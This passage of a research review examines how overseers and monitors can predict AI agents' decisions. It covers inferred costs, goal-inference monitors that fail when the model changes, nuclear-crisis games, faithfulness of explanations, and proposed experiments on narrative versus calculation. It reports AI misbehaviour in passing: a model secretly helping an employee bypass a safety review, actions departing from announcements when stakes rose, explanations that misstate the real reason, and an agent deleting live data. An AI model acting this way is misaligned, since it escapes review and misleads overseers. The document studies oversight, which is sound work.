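The models were bad at describing how they weighed errors, and often exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. But the comparison favours the inferred weightings, because Yamin and colleagues appear to have scored them on the same decisions they were inferred from. The middle column therefore shows how well the weightings fit those decisions rather than how well they predict new ones. In some tasks the models also deferred almost every time, so simply predicting that they would always defer would have scored well too.

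For the last column, the researchers added to the prompt the probability a model had stated in a separate conversation. The decisions became much more orderly, and those of GPT-5 with high reasoning fitted perfectly. Models seem able to act on a probability when it is in the prompt. However, the costs that explained their decisions also changed, and the models became more willing to commit to a diagnosis.

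If an agent's values are fixed, new information about the odds should change its choices only by changing its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues tested this by giving models the true probabilities and predicting how much their decisions would improve if their costs stayed the same. The predictions had a slightly negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvements. When the researchers instead told the models which costs to use, the correlation was 0.56. Most models then moved in the right direction, but even GPT-5 with high reasoning moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. The correlations rose to 0.75 and 0.91 when the researchers inferred the costs again after each change. An overseer can't do that in advance, because it requires the decisions she is trying to predict.

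*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models rarely made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It does not establish whether their preferences would persist in other economic settings or when the models deliberate. Yamin and colleagues' results suggest that adding even one line to the prompt can change these preferences.

### Inferring what an agent is after

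A monitor may be able to work out an agent's goal from its actions alone. Starace and Soule tested this in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* by having Llama 3.1-8B play characters exploring a grid full of encounters. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks from the game Dungeons & Dragons, such as "lawful good" or "chaotic evil". The researchers call these outlooks belief systems, but they concern right and wrong, not probabilities. They then trained neural networks to identify a character's motivation and moral outlook from records of play.

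The networks identified the motivation 98 to 100% of the time but the outlook only 34% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A character that wants wealth keeps going after valuables, whereas characters with different outlooks may all help a stranger. In one game, a "chaotic evil" character in a hurry reported a prison warden for abuse because the prisoners' sobbing "sounded urgent". Safety training may have stopped Llama from fully playing evil characters.

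Not knowing an agent's reasons does little harm when all the possible reasons lead to the same action. Two agents may both help a merchant, one from compassion and the other because the rules require it, and a monitor can predict both correctly without telling them apart. Its predictions will go wrong when the rules forbid helping, because the two reasons then favor different actions. Conviction Narrative Theory would treat the reason behind an action as part of the agent's narrative, and an overseer most needs to know it in situations she hasn't seen before.

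The good result for motivations also depended on the model. When Starace and Soule used the same networks on games played by three other models, accuracy fell to 59–64% for motivations and 11–22% for outlooks. The networks labelled 99% of the games played by a larger Llama model "lawful good". A monitor could fail in the same way, without warning, when a company replaces the model the monitor was trained on. Monitoring a real agent would probably be harder, because the characters in these games had profiles written into their prompts and the researchers kept only games in which the characters mostly followed those profiles.

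### Announced moves in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention to the opponent and privately chose an action. Each action had a place on a points scale that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, at 1,000 points. Payne counted an announcement or forecast as correct if it was within 50 points of the action taken.

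| Model | Its action matched its announcement | Its forecast matched the opponent's action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 51% |

Claude's average hides how much its reliability varied with the stakes. It did what it had announced 84% of the time at the bottom of the ladder, but only 27% of the time in the middle and 40% near the top, where it usually went further than it had said. An overseer who had learned to trust its announcements when little was at stake would have been wrong to rely on them when the stakes were higher.

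But these announcements were messages to an opponent, and bluffing is part of such a game. The models forecast their opponents' moves but never forecast their own for a neutral observer, so the results don't show whether they could have. At least one apparent mismatch came from a random accident built into the simulation. GPT-5.2 announced and chose a nuclear campaign worth 725 points, but the accident turned it into all-out war.

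GPT-5.2's behaviour was also very different in games with a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game was 175 points without a deadline and 900 with one. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline. Just before the nuclear campaign, Gemini forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats.

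Payne suggests that training had given GPT-5.2 a strong but not absolute preference for restraint. A calculating agent might have behaved similarly, because restraint keeps options open when there is another turn but is worth much less when defeat is certain at the end of this one. In one deadline game GPT-5.2 wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". An overseer who knew how much it valued winning might have foreseen that it would become less restrained, whereas a statistical model of its open-ended games would have predicted more restraint. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not have been the only cause.

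### What written reasons add

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that affected a decision and correctly describes how those factors worked together. Few explanations that people give would meet this standard. An overseer can work with a less faithful explanation, provided that reading it improves her predictions.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this improvement for 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. Other models saw the answer to one case and predicted the answer to its pair, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

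gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80% to 86%, for instance, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The actual gains were between 11% and 37%. Models' own explanations also helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones, so models' explanations of their own answers probably contain some self-knowledge.

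Between 5 and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and gave "not taking active measures" as its principle. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The rule "spare the women" predicts both choices, and an overseer could have found it by comparing the choices and ignoring the explanation.

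Longer reasoning gives an overseer more to read, but the overseer can't easily tell which parts matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models from each step of their solutions to mathematics problems and recorded how often they reached the same final answer. In one solution, a step that began "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" had no effect on how often the model reached that answer. A later step, in which the model suspected an error in the position of a point, raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Other language models, asked to pick out the steps that mattered from the text, did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible.

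Cox and colleagues showed with yes-or-no questions that a model's internal activity can reveal its answer before it starts to reason. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found the same in two small models deciding whether to use a software tool. The researchers then altered that activity to push the models towards using a tool. One model was asked to play the song "Baby Shark" but had only a volume control. It normally explained that it couldn't play music, but after the intervention its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

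*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model whose decision to intervene or stay silent formed during its reasoning. Before the model began reasoning, its internal activity held little information about the decision beyond what was in the input text. When the researchers switched reasoning off, the decision was already present in that activity at the start.

An overseer who can read the network's activity can easily predict a decision the model makes early, but that doesn't tell her what the model would do if the scenario changed. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a model's conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. Three tools for reading the model's internal activity did not improve Claude's predictions. Their outputs often mentioned both the edited detail and the behaviour,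 but almost never that one had caused the other.

Models can also propose such edits themselves. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are better at finding edits that would reverse their own decisions. One style of prompt made the proposed edits more like those people would choose, but less likely to reverse the decision.

### When a small change brings another story

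An agent that acts on narratives could be easier to predict than one that calculates. Suppose the PocketOS agent had decided that the credential mismatch was left over from testing and stopped considering other explanations. An overseer who knew this could have predicted the deletion without knowing any probabilities. With the values invented earlier, a calculating agent would delete the volume if it estimated a 1 in 1,100 chance of losing live data, but would stop to ask if it estimated 1 in 900. No overseer could know another system's beliefs that precisely. An agent is also more likely to state an explanation in its written reasoning than to give the odds.

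Some broad habits hold across situations, as one would expect if models play fairly stable characters, or if they are calculating agents with stable values. In Payne's games, no model made even a minimal concession, and Claude never chose all-out nuclear war. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that 20 models had similar preferences among tasks they then had to carry out.

It is hard to know when the story will change. Karvonen and colleagues searched real conversations for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find the cause. One model turned a light comedy into a tale of psychological decline because the request said "I'm hooked on being accepted". When they changed this to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy. Another model helped an employee get around a safety review in secret because a line in its instructions told it to be "direct, honest, and bold".

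In the clearest case, Gemma 3 had to explain a short function that returned a random number. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The arithmetic was the same in both versions, so the model seems to have relied on what a function with inputs named "max" and "min" normally does.

These cases show that a few words can redirect a model, but not how often this happens, because the researchers searched for surprising cases. They also ran the models without extended reasoning. Not all of the cases involve narratives. The comedy is a story in the ordinary sense, and a writer might reasonably take "hooked" as a hint about tone, but the mistake about the function could come from a simple association between names and ranges.

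A calculating agent can also change its choice abruptly, as the 1 in 900 example shows. But it does so only when the odds or the stakes change, and an overseer can at least look for such changes. An agent that acts on whichever explanation fits could be swayed by the name of a storage volume or a remark in an earlier email. Such details may be good evidence about the situation, which would sway a calculating agent too, or they may only make one story come to mind more easily.

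An overseer who can run the model can test its response to an edit instead of predicting it. Karvonen and colleagues' system does this automatically, with 5 to 15 edits per behaviour, for about $1 to $2. But it can only try changes that someone, or another model, has thought of. The overseer's list of tested changes may therefore be incomplete, much like the toaster executive's three outcomes, which left out the regulator even though their probabilities added up to 1.

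## Experiments that could tell the two apart

Editing a prompt and watching the agent shows that a detail affects its choice, but not whether it does so through the story or the odds. An experimenter has to control both to find out. Most of the tests can use one invented situation, in which an agent that looks after a website notices a fault at night. The agent can roll back to yesterday's version of the software, which is certain to cause 25 minutes of downtime, or wait for the fault to clear. There is a 70% chance that the fault is minor and waiting causes 10 minutes of downtime, and a 30% chance that it is serious and waiting causes 100 minutes.

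### A good story against the better bet

The most direct test would independently vary how much better one option is on average and how well that option fits the narrative about the situation, so that the two factors favour the same option in some cases and conflict in others. This experiment is a proposal, but researchers have run several parts of it.

Waiting loses an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37 minutes, which is 12 more than rolling back. The experimenter could still write a log that makes waiting look natural. For example, a nightly backup starts, the disk and the site slow down, and the backup is due to finish in ten minutes. A second log could contain similar but unconnected entries. A third could build up to a botched software release, so that rolling back looks natural.

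A log pointing to a backup is also evidence that the fault is minor, so the prompt has to give odds that already take every detail into account. It could state, for instance, that 700 of 1,000 past incidents with exactly these log entries were minor. An agent that calculates then has no reason to move away from 70%, however coherent the log is.

After many such choices, the experimenter would fit this equation:

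log-odds of waiting = *a* + *b* × value difference + *c* × coherence difference

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of waiting to the chance of rolling back. The value difference is the average number of minutes that waiting saves, here −12. The coherence difference is how well waiting fits the log, on a scale from 0 to 100, minus how well rolling back fits it. The coefficient *a* is the agent's leaning towards waiting when both differences are zero, *b* is its sensitivity to the value difference, and *c* is its sensitivity to the coherence difference.

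Suppose that *a* is 0, *b* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.04. When neither option has a coherence advantage, the log-odds of waiting are −1.2 and the agent waits 23% of the time. A log that gives waiting a 40-point coherence advantage adds 1.6, raising the log-odds to 0.4 and the rate to 60%. Dividing *c* by *b* gives 0.4, so each point of coherence offsets 0.4 minutes of downtime, and this log offsets 16 minutes. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* used options of equal value, so its results could not yield such a figure.

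An agent that only calculated would have a *c* of zero, and one that ignored the odds would have a *b* of zero. Most agents would probably fall in between, and a positive *c* could then mean only that the agent slightly prefers doing what looks normal. A more informative test is to add a term that multiplies the value difference by the strength of the story. If the agent's sensitivity to minutes fell towards zero as one explanation became more coherent, the agent would be doing something close to what Conviction Narrative Theory describes.

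Sun and colleagues fitted a term of this kind to models' shopping choices to see whether presenting a purchase as a pleasure changed how the models traded price against quality. This framing makes people care less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue showed both changes, and 12% showed the reverse of both. Although the cues reliably changed what the models bought, they did not reliably change how the models weighed price and quality, which looks more like an added preference than a different way of deciding.

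### Rating coherence

Raters should not see the odds or the minutes when they rate the logs. They should rate separately whether a continuation is a coherent ending to a situation and whether they expected it, as the raters do in *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026), because the two are easy to confuse. Sun and colleagues had a second model rate the quality of products that the first had described, and the two models' ratings had a correlation of 0.96. This agreement gives some support for using models as raters, but models that learned from similar text may share the same mistakes, so people should rate at least a sample of the logs.

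The probability that the model under test gives to a text tracks coherence, but it can't replace the raters. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) reports that every model gave incoherent events a lower probability than coherent ones. But an agent may also write whatever usually comes next, without relying on a story or on odds, and a measure based on text probability would count that habit as sensitivity to coherence. More coherent text can also be less predictable. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that stories by people scored higher than stories by models on nearly every measure of coherence, yet the human text was harder for models to predict. With enough varied logs, an experimenter could put coherence and predictability into the equation as separate terms.

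### Does the less likely fault count?

The same website can test for digitization. With the original numbers, an agent that weighs both faults should roll back, since waiting loses 37 minutes on average and rolling back loses 25. Now suppose waiting loses only 30 minutes when the fault is serious. The average loss from waiting falls to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 minutes, and the agent should wait. An agent that digitizes treats the fault as minor, so it expects to lose 10 minutes and waits in both cases.

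An agent that always waits would look the same, so the test needs more than two cases. The table adds three cases and an agent that always prepares for the worst.

| Chance that the fault is serious | Minutes lost if serious | Average loss from waiting | Weighs both faults | Digitizes | Prepares for the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 37 | Roll back | Wait | Roll back |
| 30% | 30 | 16 | Wait | Wait | Roll back |
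| 70% | 100 | 73 | Roll back | Roll back | Roll back |
| 70% | 30 | 24 | Wait | Roll back | Roll back |
| 10% | 100 | 19 | Wait | Wait | Roll back |

The last row tests for an agent that rolls back whenever the possible loss is as large as 100 minutes, whatever its probability. Such an agent would match the careful one in the first four rows but not in the fifth.

A finer version would keep the chance of a serious fault at 30% and gradually raise the number of minutes lost by waiting when the fault is serious. An agent that weighs both faults should switch from waiting to rolling back when that loss reaches 60 minutes, because the expected loss from waiting is then 7 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 minutes, the same as from rolling back. An agent that prepares for the worst should switch at 25 minutes, and one that digitizes should never switch. An agent might also pick one explanation at random on each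 run, in proportion to its probability. It would roll back in about 30% of runs whenever the loss from a serious fault is above 25 minutes, so the experimenter has to run each case many times to recognise it.

People tend not to digitize when the less likely possibility is dangerous. A serious fault can count as a danger, so an agent with the same habit might roll back for that reason and appear to be weighing the probabilities. The experimenter could therefore add a version about gains, in which waiting has a 70% chance of saving 10 minutes of work and a 30% chance of saving 100, and the alternative saves 25 for certain. An agent that digitizes would take the certain 25, although waiting saves 37 minutes on average. A cautious agent would also take the 25, but it would have rolled back in the first version, where digitizing means waiting.

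Smolin and Wilder came close to this with their prompts about thresholds, costs and bets, some of which called for action at a probability as low as 5%. An agent that digitized by rounding an unlikely event down to zero would not act at 5% or at 20%. The strongest of the three models they illustrate, GPT-5.6 Terra, began to act close to the instructed threshold in all three versions, while weaker models often needed a higher probability when the prompt described a bet. So a strong model can avoid digitizing, at least when the prompt states the stakes.

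The experimenter also needs to know what odds the agent had in mind when it chose. Asking in a separate conversation is risky. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. This suggests letting the agent reason about the fault, copying the conversation at that point, and asking one copy for the odds and the other for a decision. If the first copy gives a serious fault a 30% chance and the second waits no matter how much a serious fault would cost, the agent is digitizing.

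### The same evidence in a different order

Mock jurors convicted more often when the prosecution's evidence came in the order of events. An experimenter could test models with four arrangements of the same testimony, with each side's evidence either in order or scattered among the witnesses. Every statement would need a date and time, since scrambling would otherwise remove information about what happened when. Models have the whole transcript in their input, so forgetting is a less likely explanation than for jurors, although a model can still overlook things. The experimenter should ask for a probability of guilt as well as a verdict. If the order changed both, the story may have influenced the verdict by changing the model's probability estimate. A change in the verdict alone would be better evidence that the story influenced the choice directly.

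In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the findings from 1,050 medical case reports one at a time, and let them stop and give a diagnosis at any point. Changing the order of the early findings changed between 29 and 53% of the outcomes. Order alone doesn't explain all of these changes, because a model that stopped early had seen different findings under each order. But outcomes still differed substantially between paired runs in which the model continued until it had seen enough to settle the diagnosis. By then it had seen the same findings in both runs, and it gave the possible diagnoses nearly the same probabilities. This is a real effect of order, but the study counted how often diagnoses differed, which doesn't show whether models found evidence more convincing when it was ordered as a story.

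The order of evidence can affect a model's beliefs for reasons that have nothing to do with stories. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) describes a test that placed the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten, with neutral filler in the other places. Four models changed their stated belief most when the evidence came first. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) predicts instead that the later of two messages has more influence. If the sources are independent, each message should add a fixed amount to a rational reader's log-odds, so the order should make no difference. In the paper's formula, however, a model partly discounts its existing belief each time it reads something new. With an invented discount of 20%, a model that starts at 50% and reads a message worth +2 followed by one worth −2 ends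 with log-odds of 0.8 × 2 − 2 = −0.4, or a probability of 40%. In the reverse order, it ends at 60%.

The juror test would therefore need many scrambled orders, with each statement appearing equally often in each position. The average over those orders would be the baseline for the story order. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) averages over orders in a similar way to reduce the effect of any one arrangement, and reports that this improved the predictions of two small models.

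Suitable trial material exists too. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases that a practising lawyer had reviewed. The cases are uncertain enough for a verdict to change, since the most common verdict in a case averaged only 64.5% of the decisions. Wu varied whether the defendant made an emotional statement but did not vary the order of the evidence. For most models, the severity of the verdict was the same with or without the statement in roughly 70 to 80% of decisions, and Wu compares this with human jurors who make up their minds early. The comparison is doubtful because a juror hears the opening remarks first and has time to settle on a story, whereas the models decided once without the statement and once with it. Their verdicts may have stayed the same because the statement contained little that bore on guilt.

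### Changing the network and keeping the prompt

It is hard to change a story without changing what else a reader could infer from it, but an experimenter with access to the network can leave the prompt alone and change how the model processes it. One proposal is to repeat the conflict experiment with the story-related features that Liu and colleagues identified switched off, and compare the results with switching off the same number of randomly chosen features. If the story-related features make stories influence decisions, *c* should fall while *b* stays about the same. If both fall, the intervention has probably just damaged the model. The models in that study were small, though, and might not respond to minutes even with all their features on, in which case the experiment could not test whether *b* is preserved.

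A matching experiment would change the model's beliefs without changing the story. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes steering a model's internal activity towards high or low confidence and measuring how often it declines to answer. In the website example, researchers would look for a pattern of internal activity that tracks how likely a serious fault is, and strengthen it. An agent that acts on probabilities should then roll back more often, and the increase should be larger when a serious fault would do more damage.

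In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the difference between a gambler's open and settled losses, which affects how much risk people take next. They found an internal pattern in Gemma 3 4B that distinguished the two, even in prompts that weren't used to find it. But steering the model along this pattern did not reliably change its bets. The median change was zero at every strength they tried. The average bet, which could range from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, rose by about 13 francs with the strongest steering in one direction and by about 12 with steering in the opposite direction.

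The null result is weaker evidence than it looks. As a check, Walsh and Barkett steered the model while it labelled each loss as open or settled, a task where the pattern ought to matter. Steering raised the share of "settled" labels only from 14% to about 20%, and accuracy stayed near chance. A pattern that hardly affects the labels is a poor tool for testing whether the underlying idea affects bets. Steering also coincided with badly formatted replies. In one group of prompts, 106 of 216 answers did not consist of exactly the two numbers requested, and discarding such answers can distort an average. Stronger steering may not help, because *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found that the effect of steering on a trait rises with strength and then falls.

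Changing the written reasoning has worked better. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. When they gave it reasoning from a different decision and forced it to move, it tended to follow that reasoning, whereas edits to its internal activity gave only limited control. Inserting reasoning could also test stories directly. An experimenter could take the reasoning in which an agent explains the website fault as a backup and insert it into a run where the log is neutral and the odds are the same. The experimenter would have to cut the text before it mentions waiting, because otherwise the agent might just be following advice.

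Okcu and colleagues also estimated what the model believed and how much it valued each position. They used these estimates to split its loss into two parts, one from uncertainty about where it was and one from moving badly given its beliefs. Before reasoning, bad moves accounted for 0.467 of a total loss of 0.681 on their scale, and afterwards for 0.268 of 0.582. So reasoning made the model's moves fit its beliefs better, even as those beliefs became less precise. The value estimates were rough, though, and predicted only 45% of the model's moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

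### When nobody knows the odds

The conflict experiment and the rollback test need known odds, because otherwise nobody can say which option is better on average. The order and network experiments can be run without known odds, since they compare the same agent's choices under different conditions.

Stating the odds in the prompt can make the decision easy for current models. In the stock-trading task in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models chose the option with the higher expected value at least 99% of the time in most conditions. When choices are that uniform, *b* is enormous and there is too little variation left to estimate *c*. We then can't tell whether a story had no influence or a substantial influence that only appears when the numbers are missing. Smaller value differences would help, but they bring back the problem with ties, where almost anything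 can decide the choice.

A better compromise is to have the agent estimate the odds from records, like the payoff histories that Ge and colleagues generated. The correct choice then depends on the history the agent saw, which can differ from the odds that produced it. If each of 20 past faults has a 30% chance of being serious, there is about a one in nine chance that three or fewer will be. An agent that saw such a history would be right to wait on a fault that might cause a 100-minute loss. The experimenter should score each choice against the history the agent saw or make every history contain exactly six serious faults.

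*TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) had small models play slot machines and learn only from messages such as "you earned a token", with no numbers. Qwen3-4B reportedly chose the best machine 89.2% of the time, against 51.1% for a standard statistical method. But when there were two machines, the better one was always number 2, so a model biased toward the number 2 would have looked like a fast learner. The reported winnings are also odd. In 500 runs of 25 choices, a machine that gives a token 65% of the time should yield about 8,100 tokens, but the paper reports 11,150 for Qwen3-4B. The design is still useful, provided that the better machine does not always have the same number.

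Under radical uncertainty even this is impossible. Suppose the website has a third kind of fault that nobody has thought of, which corrupts data if left alone and wastes 5,000 minutes. In the case where a serious fault wastes 30 minutes, waiting loses 16 on average. If the third fault has a chance of one in 1,000, that average rises to about 21 and the agent should still wait. If the chance is one in 100, the average rises to about 66 and the agent should roll back. No record could show which chance is right, because the fault has never happened, so the experimenter can't mark either choice as a mistake.

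The remaining approach is to look for characteristic patterns, an idea Johnson and colleagues borrow from research on number. People tell two large quantities apart more easily when the ratio between them is bigger, which suggests that they represent such quantities approximately. Similarly, Johnson and colleagues looked for biases that would follow from using narratives, such as giving extra weight to news about the future. No single bias was decisive, so they argued from the combination. To test an agent, an experimenter could present it with a fault that no record covers, then either change only what follows from the explanation the agent considers less likely, or attach a cause to a recent trend that the agent had first seen without one. An agent that chooses by narrative should ignore the first change and respond to the second.

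This argument is weaker for models than for people, because a model that learned from human writing may reproduce its biases without going through the process that caused them. It can help to vary a task on which a model's answers resemble people's. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) does this with the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing gamble that has an infinite expected value, but people will pay very little to play it. The researchers cap the prize, offer repeated plays, and change the player's wealth or occupation. A model that bids low because it understands something about the gamble should adjust its bid sensibly in response to these changes, while one that has memorised what people say may not.

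### Other things that could produce the result

A story can introduce consequences that the experimenter did not intend. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), most models shown only the payoffs acted selfishly in 490 versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other. In realistic settings they cooperated more, and they mentioned effects on other people in their reasoning. An agent reading about a backup might likewise worry about spoiling it. Some minutes may also matter more than others. Mikaelson and colleagues make a similar point about money, noting that someone who refuses a gamble may dislike risk or may simply have no use for more money. The experimenter can state in the prompt that every minute counts the same and nothing else matters, but this makes the problem look more like an exam.

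Models may also recognise that they are in an experiment, as Bose's gpt-oss-120B did when the prompt named the study. Hiding the name isn't enough if the puzzle is famous. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) includes the question about whether Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, is a bank teller, in close to its original wording. A model can answer that from memory, rightly or wrongly. New logs from an ordinary-looking system are safer. The experimenter can also analyse separately any runs in which the agent writes that it might be in a test, but this is only a partial check because an agent can suspect a test without writing it down.

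Any rewriting changes some of a model's choices. *Framing Matters* reports that ordinary paraphrases changed 18 to 22% of decisions in three small models, while narration with value-laden wording changed 36 to 47%. More vivid narration had little more effect than paraphrasing. The experimenter therefore needs to test several paraphrases of each log and check that the story changes more decisions than they do. The experimenter should also swap the order and labels of the options.

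Finally, a model's choices vary from run to run. If an agent waits about half the time, running each of two logs 100 times can detect a difference of about 14 percentage points, but smaller differences could easily be chance. Making the model choose the most likely word every time doesn't solve this. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) points out that a model at that setting will reproduce the same text from any point in its reasoning, so getting the same answer every time is not evidence that the model had already settled on that answer.

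More runs of the same log are also less useful than more logs. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) surveyed people and found that their answers varied much more across moral dilemmas than across respondents. A dilemma one standard deviation above average would have moved an undecided person from 50% to about 78%, while a respondent one standard deviation above average would have been at 63% on an average dilemma. If incidents vary as much for models, a thousand runs of one log about a backup would give a precise answer about that log but very little information about stories in general.
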